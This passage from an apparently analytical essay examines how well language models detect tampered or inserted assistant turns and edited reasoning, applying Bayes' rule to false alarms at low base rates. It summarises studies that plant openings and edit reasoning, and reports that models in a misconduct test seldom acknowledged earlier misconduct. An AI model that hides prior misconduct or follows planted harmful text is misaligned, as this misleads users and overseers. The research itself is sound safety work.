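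Several of these reasons would also apply to genuine turns. The structural complaint in the reasoning condition was mostly about a visible tag that marks the start of a reasoning passage, but the untouched replies published as examples for that condition also contain the tag. In one of those replies, Opus prefers a ceramic mug partly for "the way it feels in your hands", and it cited this kind of experience elsewhere as proof of tampering.

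Yet Opus didn't disown many such replies. With reasoning allowed, its balanced accuracy on opposing insertions was 96%, so its false positive rate was at most 8%. If most of the genuine replies had the tag, something else must have helped Opus tell them from insertions.

### Edited reasoning

Models do much worse at detecting whether someone has edited a long chain of reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four models with public weights on science, mathematics and general exam questions. They left a random half of the reasoning traces untouched and changed the rest, for example by inserting an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest, deleting the second half of the trace, or substituting another model's reasoning. They told the model that someone might have modified its reasoning.

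Accuracy was generally only a little above 50%, and often not significantly so. On the science and general questions, models usually failed to detect even the deletion of half the reasoning. The study reports overall accuracy but no separate false positive rate. Because half the traces were untouched, an accuracy of 60% would fit any false positive rate from 0% to 80%.

In one variation, the inserted sentence was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step. Accuracy fell well below 50%. If half the traces were again untouched, the models must have flagged untouched traces as edited more often than they flagged edited ones, unless the scoring software counted missing verdicts as errors.

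The models were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were noticing abnormal reasoning in general. If so, they could also disown genuine traces, because models produce abnormal reasoning too. For example, Qwen correctly identified a substituted trace because the argument supported option D but the conclusion named option C, a mistake that a model can also make on its own.

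An unlikely token sampled by chance could have the same effect. In a separate test, the models had to identify which step had been changed. Kimi K2.5 recognized a paraphrased step by its opening, "Option D suggests", because the steps for the other options used "This means". If Kimi had sampled "suggests" at low probability while writing the list, its own step would have broken the pattern too.

### When nobody asks

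All these rates come from models that were asked about tampering. When Napa and colleagues gave no warning, the models didn't comment on oddities in their reasoning, whether or not it had been tampered with.

Wang and colleagues found much the same in ordinary chats. They copied 198 conversations from public datasets, replaced one assistant turn in most of the copies, and asked 14 models only to continue them. Every model mentioned possible tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations, with or without a replaced turn, so both false positives and correct detections were rare when models weren't asked about tampering.

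When the researchers asked the models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that a turn had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUC of 0.80. If its ratings for untouched and replaced turns formed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half the replacements would also flag about 12% of the untouched turns. GPT-4.1 Mini, at 0.34, found the untouched turns more suspicious on average. (The tested models hadn't written the untouched turns in these conversations, so these are false reports of tampering and not cases of a model disowning its own work.)

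### Accidents and tampering

A model can also disown a reply without attributing it to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues asked ten public models Lindsey's question, whether a reply was intended or an accident. As controls, they used replies to 1,085 harmful requests, with no planted text in the replies. Depending on the model, the models did not claim between 14% and 84% of these replies as intended.

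Unlikely draws can't explain these errors, because the software always took the model's most likely token. The measure is also broad enough to count apologies as rejections, and in the condition with planted text it sometimes counted responses that just repeated the model's safety policy.

The researchers separately asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, which is closer to asking whether the model disowns it. For the seven models with full results on both questions, the rates were:

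| Model | Own reply not claimed as meant | Own reply called tampered with | Reply with planted opening called tampered with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | 2.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.0% | 30.7% | 31.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 62.5% | 11.7% | 29.1% |

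Qwen3-4B failed to stand by 84% of its own replies but never reported tampering. Gemma-3-4B reported tampering in almost a third of its replies, whether or not there had been any. The larger Gemma-3-27B did worse in a test on 584 of the prompts, reporting tampering 12 percentage points more often for its own replies than for those with a planted opening. The classifier that sorted the answers about tampering was wrong about 4% of the time, so differences of a few points may mean nothing.

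When a system prompt described the assistant as gullible and insecure, the share of its own replies that Llama-3.1-8B claimed to have meant fell from 56% to about 8%. It still denied tampering in 98% of cases. The prompt seems to have made the model less confident that it meant its replies without leading it to attribute them to someone else.

Training can reduce these errors. After Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to claim its own replies and reject planted ones, the share of its own replies it failed to claim fell from 60% to between 20% and 29% on new prompts. But the training didn't improve answers to the tampering question, and it made most models more likely to continue a harmful planted opening.

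### High temperatures and forgotten roles

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) comes closest to testing unlikely tokens directly. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles at several temperatures and later judged whether it had written them. For summaries written at temperatures up to 1.0, it gave the answer "me" an average probability of 0.85 to 0.88. For those written at 2.5 and above, that probability fell sharply.

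A surprisal cue would produce that collapse. At a temperature of 2.5, the hundred rare names for the dog would make up 87% of draws, so a summary written at that setting should be full of tokens to which the model assigns low probability. But such text is also likely to be incoherent, which may be why the model disowned it. The test used only about 30 summaries per condition, and it showed the text inside a question rather than as an assistant turn.

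Low surprisal wasn't enough for Llama to classify a text as its own either. It assigned high probability to famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare, but still classified them as someone else's. It also classified summaries by its base model as its own about as confidently as summaries it had written itself.

Changing the instructions mattered far more than any ordinary temperature. G. also had Llama write summaries in various roles, at a temperature of 0.7, and then judge them without the role. Llama gave "me" a probability of 0.89 for the summaries it wrote as a librarian and 0.05 for those it wrote as a pirate. When it kept the same role for judging, the average was 0.78. If the same holds for assistant turns, a developer who deletes a role instruction from a stored conversation could make the model disown nearly everything it wrote in that role.

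## What a disowned turn is worth when insertions are rare

Even if a model seldom disowns its own turns, most of the turns it disowns will be its own if insertions are rarer than those mistakes.

### From error rates to a share of real insertions

Suppose a model detects 35% of insertions, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when researchers planted the opening of its answer, and disowns 1% of its own turns. The 1% is an assumption, since Opus disowned none of its own turns in that test. If 100 out of 100,000 turns contain inserted text, the model disowns 35 of those and 999 of the 99,900 genuine turns, so only 3.4% of the turns it disowns contain an insertion. If half of the 100,000 turns contained insertions, the model would disown 17,500 of them and 500 genuine turns, and 97% of the turns it disowned would contain an insertion.

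This share is the positive predictive value. If $b$ is the base rate, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false positive rate per turn, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{bD}{bD + (1-b)F}$$

The numerator is the share of all turns that contain an insertion and that the model disowns. The denominator adds the genuine turns that it disowns by mistake. With a detection rate of 35%, the results are:

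| Turns with inserted text | False positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 78% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.4% | 26% | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.35% | 3.4% | 26% |

A better detection rate does little to increase the share of disowned turns that were really inserted. If one turn in a thousand is inserted and the false positive rate is 1%, a model that detected every insertion would still be right about only 9% of the turns it disowned. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share above 9%, even if the model missed 65% of insertions.

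The base rate also affects what it means when a model claims a turn. If half of all turns contain insertions, 40% of the turns this model claims contain them too. If one turn in a thousand contains an insertion, the figure is 0.07%, but it was already only 0.1% before the model answered.

Test results can therefore make a model look much more reliable than it would be in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues asked models to rate how suspicious a turn was, using 2,376 items with a replaced turn and 396 without. For Claude Opus 4.6, a threshold that caught half the replacements would flag roughly 12% of the untouched turns. About 96% of the flagged turns in this test would be real replacements. If only one turn in a thousand were replaced, 0.4% of the flagged turns would be. The AUC is 0.80 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how common replacements are.

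### When the measured error rate is zero

If a model's false positive rate is $F$, the chance that it judges $n$ genuine turns without a mistake is $(1-F)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $F$ is about $3/n$, so statisticians take $3/n$ as the upper 95% confidence limit after a test with no errors, which is called the rule of three.

If a model wrongly disowned none of its own turns in 1,500 trials, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.2%. If one turn in a thousand contained an insertion and the model detected 35% of insertions, only 15% of the turns it disowned would then contain one, compared with all of them if the false-alarm rate were zero.

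For Opus 4.5, the 652 questions put an upper limit of about 0.5% on the false-positive rate, so as few as 7% of disowned turns could be real insertions. Showing that at least half were real would take about 8,600 error-free trials, and showing that 90% were would take about 77,000. Those trials would also have to resemble ordinary use, and short answers about settled preferences may not.

### The same rule in nats

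Bayes' rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a turn contains an insertion, after seeing some evidence, are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns this into addition:

$$\ln(\text{odds after}) = \ln(\text{likelihood ratio}) - \ln\frac{1-b}{b}$$

If one turn in a thousand is inserted, the last term is 6.9 nats, and the evidence has to exceed that before an insertion is more likely than not. If a model detects 35% of insertions and disowns 1% of genuine turns, a disowned turn has a likelihood ratio of 35, or 3.6 nats. This falls 3.4 nats short, so the odds are still about 28 to 1 against an insertion.

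A single token with a surprisal of 6.9 nats might seem to be just enough. But if the other author would have written it with probability $r$, the evidence it supplies is

$$\ln\frac{r}{p} = s + \ln r$$

where $p$ is the model's own probability and $s$ is the surprisal. Since $r$ can't exceed 1, $\ln r$ is never positive, and the surprisal is the most evidence for insertion that the token can provide. It provides that much only if the other author was certain to write that token, and even then the odds are only about even.

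If an author named half of all dogs *Biscuit*, the name would provide 6.2 nats of evidence for an insertion, and the chance of an insertion would be 33%. If the author picked all 101 names equally often, the name would provide 2.3 nats, and the chance would be 1%.

These figures assume that the checker knows where the insertion would be. Suppose instead that one turn in a thousand contains a single inserted token, which could be at any of 1,000 positions. The odds against any particular token being the inserted one are then about a million to one, or 13.8 nats. *Scarf* in place of *the* also has a surprisal of 13.8 nats, so the odds that even *scarf* was inserted are no better than even.

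The verdicts of small public models usually provide much less evidence than this. Nguyen and colleagues asked ten models whether they had meant their replies to harmful requests, with and without a planted opening that changed whether the model refused. The opening made the largest difference for Qwen3-14B, which declined to claim 87% of the replies with a planted opening and 13% of those without. That is a likelihood ratio of 6.6, or 1.9 nats. If one reply in a thousand had a planted opening, fewer than 1% of the replies it declined to claim would contain one. When asked about tampering, it almost always answered no in both conditions, so those answers provided no evidence.

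### How common insertions are

There seem to be no published figures on how often developers prefill. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists common reasons to prefill, such as avoiding unnecessary refusals and resuming an interrupted reply, but gives no frequencies. The rates below for chat products and developer interfaces are therefore assumptions.

In a chat product, users normally type only in their own turns, and the company's software keeps the history. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* distinguishes claude.ai and Claude Code, which manage the conversation themselves, from applications whose developers assemble the messages. If one assistant turn in 10,000 on a chat product contained inserted text, then for a model with the error rates above, 0.35% of the turns it disowned would actually contain inserted text.

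Developers have more opportunities to insert text. Claude models from the 4.6 generation onwards reject a prefill at the end of a conversation, but Anthropic says developers can still add assistant messages elsewhere. The newer check for edited history does not prevent this, because it applies only when a developer sends back Claude's earlier reasoning, and the developer can leave that out. With models that still accept prefills, developers can also write the start of the current reply.

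If one turn in 100 on a developer interface contains inserted text, the positive predictive value is 26%, but that average may fit hardly any individual application. The base rate is 100% for a program that inserts a curly brace at the start of every reply and zero for one that never edits a turn. If the first program's developer replaces the brace with an instruction in the system prompt, as Anthropic now recommends, its base rate also falls to zero.

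The base rate also depends on what counts as an insertion. When Claude Fable 5.2 declines a request, a developer can have Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 answer instead, and the conversation may then return to Fable. Fable would be correct to disown that answer later, even though nobody had tampered with the conversation.

Researchers set the base rate of inserted turns in a safety test, and they often set it high. Wang and colleagues' misconduct test used 500 synthetic transcripts, so every earlier assistant turn was planted and "not me" was always the right answer. Their tests on harmless tasks used transcripts from six models. For GPT-5.2 and the other models outside the Claude family, about five in six of those transcripts came from a different model.

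### Guessing the setting

A model used in more than one of these settings could make fewer mistakes by inferring which one it is in. The system prompt and available tools may help. The question itself may also help, because ordinary users seldom ask whether somebody inserted the model's last reply.

Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is a test, that half of the tests contain an insertion, and that ordinary conversations never do. Insertions then occur in 0.05% of all conversations. Suppose also that every test ends with a question about tampering, as does one ordinary conversation in a thousand. About half of the conversations with the question are then tests, so about a quarter contain an insertion. With the error rates used above, the positive predictive value rises from 1.7% across all conversations to 92% among those with the question.

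A model that relied on this would do badly when an ordinary user happened to ask, because the question would make it more suspicious of its own reply even though the conversation contained no insertion.

Researchers can also tell the model the base rate. G. and Lindsey told Llama that there was a 50% probability that researchers had written the beginning of its response. A model that disowns a turn whenever an insertion is more likely than not would need a likelihood ratio above 999 at a base rate of one in a thousand, but only above 1 at a base rate of 50%. If the model believes what it was told, its threshold falls by 6.9 nats, even though the text is the same.

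Suppose a model's suspicion scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for genuine turns and one for insertions, with means 3 standard deviations apart. The last column gives the positive predictive value when insertions really occur in one turn in a thousand.

| Base rate the model assumes | Insertions detected | Genuine turns disowned | Disowned turns with an insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
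| 0.1% | 21% | 0.007% | 75% |

A model that learned to expect insertions half the time, from a prompt or from balanced training examples, would raise a great many false alarms in ordinary use. A model that was equally good at telling inserted turns from its own but expected insertions one time in a thousand would do poorly in a balanced test.

Actual models separate the two less well. The best result in Wang and colleagues' test of suspicion ratings was a separation of 1.2 standard deviations, for Claude Opus 4.6. If its ratings followed the same bell curves, a 50% base rate would justify catching 73% of insertions at the cost of disowning 27% of genuine turns. At one in a thousand, it would justify disowning almost nothing, and the model would catch about one insertion in eight million. This could be part of the reason that models almost never mention tampering unless someone asks, though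 a model that never considered the possibility would be just as silent. (Real insertions can also be cruder than a bell curve allows. One test item put a passage about a software library into a conversation about a Holocaust denier, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave it a suspicion rating of 100 out of 100.)

It isn't clear whether Llama used the 50% figure, because the prompt also described what to look for and had no option for answering "unsure". Llama gave the five planted openings probabilities of 56% to 99%. If those were correct at a base rate of 50%, the correct probabilities at a base rate of one in a thousand would be only 0.1% to 9%. A researcher could test whether Llama uses the stated probability by changing it, keeping the answer fixed, and checking how much the verdict changes.

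### Weighing the two mistakes

Whether to disown a turn also depends on what each mistake costs. Let $C_F$ be the cost of disowning a genuine turn and $C_M$ the cost of missing an insertion. If $P$ is the probability of an insertion given all the evidence, disowning the turn has an expected cost of $(1-P)C_F$, and accepting it has an expected cost of $P\,C_M$. Disowning is cheaper when

$$P > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

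or, in terms of the likelihood ratio, when

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-b}{b} \cdot \frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

Choosing the cheaper option for every turn also gives the lowest expected loss overall.

Suppose a coding agent is far into a long task and one in 100 of its turns contains an insertion, usually a harmless formatting change. Throwing away a genuine plan is much worse than overlooking a formatting change. Anthropic tells developers who remove injected text from a conversation to also remove every later block of Claude's reasoning, so a false alarm could erase most of the agent's reasoning.

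If wrongly disowning a turn is 20 times as harmful as missing an insertion, the agent should disown a turn only when the probability of an insertion exceeds 95%. Reaching that probability takes a likelihood ratio of 1,980, but the agent's "not me" verdict has a ratio of only 35. Over 10,000 turns, acting on every "not me" verdict would cause 2,045 units of harm, where one unit is the harm from a missed insertion, compared with 100 units if the agent ignored the verdicts.

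Suppose an agent pays invoices, and an earlier assistant turn includes the claim that the user has approved a new bank account. If that claim was planted, the money could go to a thief. Suppose also that one turn in a thousand contains an insertion, and that missing an insertion is 200 times as bad as asking the user to confirm. The agent should then ask whenever the probability of an insertion exceeds 0.5%. A "not me" raises that probability from 0.1% to 3.4%, so the agent should ask, even though the approval is still about 97% likely to be genuine.

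Over 100,000 turns, this policy would produce a total loss of about 14,000 units, compared with 20,000 for never asking. One unit is now the loss from asking once. If a missed insertion were 10,000 times as bad as asking, the agent should ask every time, because even when it judged a turn to be its own, the 0.07% chance that it was wrong would exceed the 0.01% threshold.

### Checking the content instead

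The payment agent can ask the user to confirm the approval without having to decide who wrote it. Similarly, a coding agent can rerun a test or reopen a file before relying on an earlier turn's description of it. These checks disrupt the work less than rejecting the turn would, so they are worthwhile even when the probability of insertion is too low to justify rejection.

Checks for inserted text also catch the model's own mistakes. If 2% of genuine turns contain a serious error and 0.1% of all turns contain an insertion, a check that is equally good at finding both will find the model's own errors about 20 times as often as insertions.

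Models already correct planted text without deciding where it came from. Wang and colleagues repeated their preference test on questions about ethics and behaviour such as seeking power. When they planted reasoning for the opposite answer, Opus 4.5 returned to its own answer 86.8% of the time, compared with 48.7% on everyday preferences. Its balanced accuracy at detecting the planted reasoning was lower than on everyday preferences, at 52.7% compared with 67.2%. In one conversation, a planted reply argued that it was wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus answered that waking her was perfectly acceptable and called its first response absurd overthinking.

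Opus answered the question about a niece correctly, so its mistake about authorship did little harm. Such a mistake matters more when an action taken in an earlier turn needs undoing. In the misconduct test, many models declined to continue but didn't mention the earlier misconduct. Opus 4.5 acknowledged it in about 48% of its replies, and most models did so in fewer than 10%. If an agent has copied a user's data without permission, the user needs to know, regardless of who wrote the command.

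When nobody warned the models about tampering, whether they checked a turn also had little to do with who wrote it. Wang and colleagues sorted the models' continuations by whether they carried on, asked for verification, corrected something or refused. Opus 4.6 carried on without question about 13 percentage points more often when a turn had been replaced than when it hadn't. It apparently asked for verification of untouched turns slightly more often, perhaps because some of the original replies were worse than the replacements and so warranted checking.

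Some planted text can't be checked this way. No outside fact shows whether a model prefers knitting to origami, and a curly brace is neither true nor false. Following such text usually does little harm, so the model can carry on without knowing who wrote it.

Where authorship itself matters, asking the same model again adds less than it seems to, because a model that reads the same text twice will probably make the same mistake twice. Two "not me" verdicts, each with a likelihood ratio of 35, would raise the chance of an insertion from 0.1% to 55% if they were independent. If the service has kept a copy of the original reply, comparing the two texts would settle whether anyone changed it afterwards. If such comparisons are expensive, the service can use the model's verdicts to help choose which turns to compare. In the example of 100,000 turns, it would make 1,034 comparisons. These would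 clear the 999 genuine turns that the model wrongly disowned and confirm 35 real insertions, but miss the other 65.
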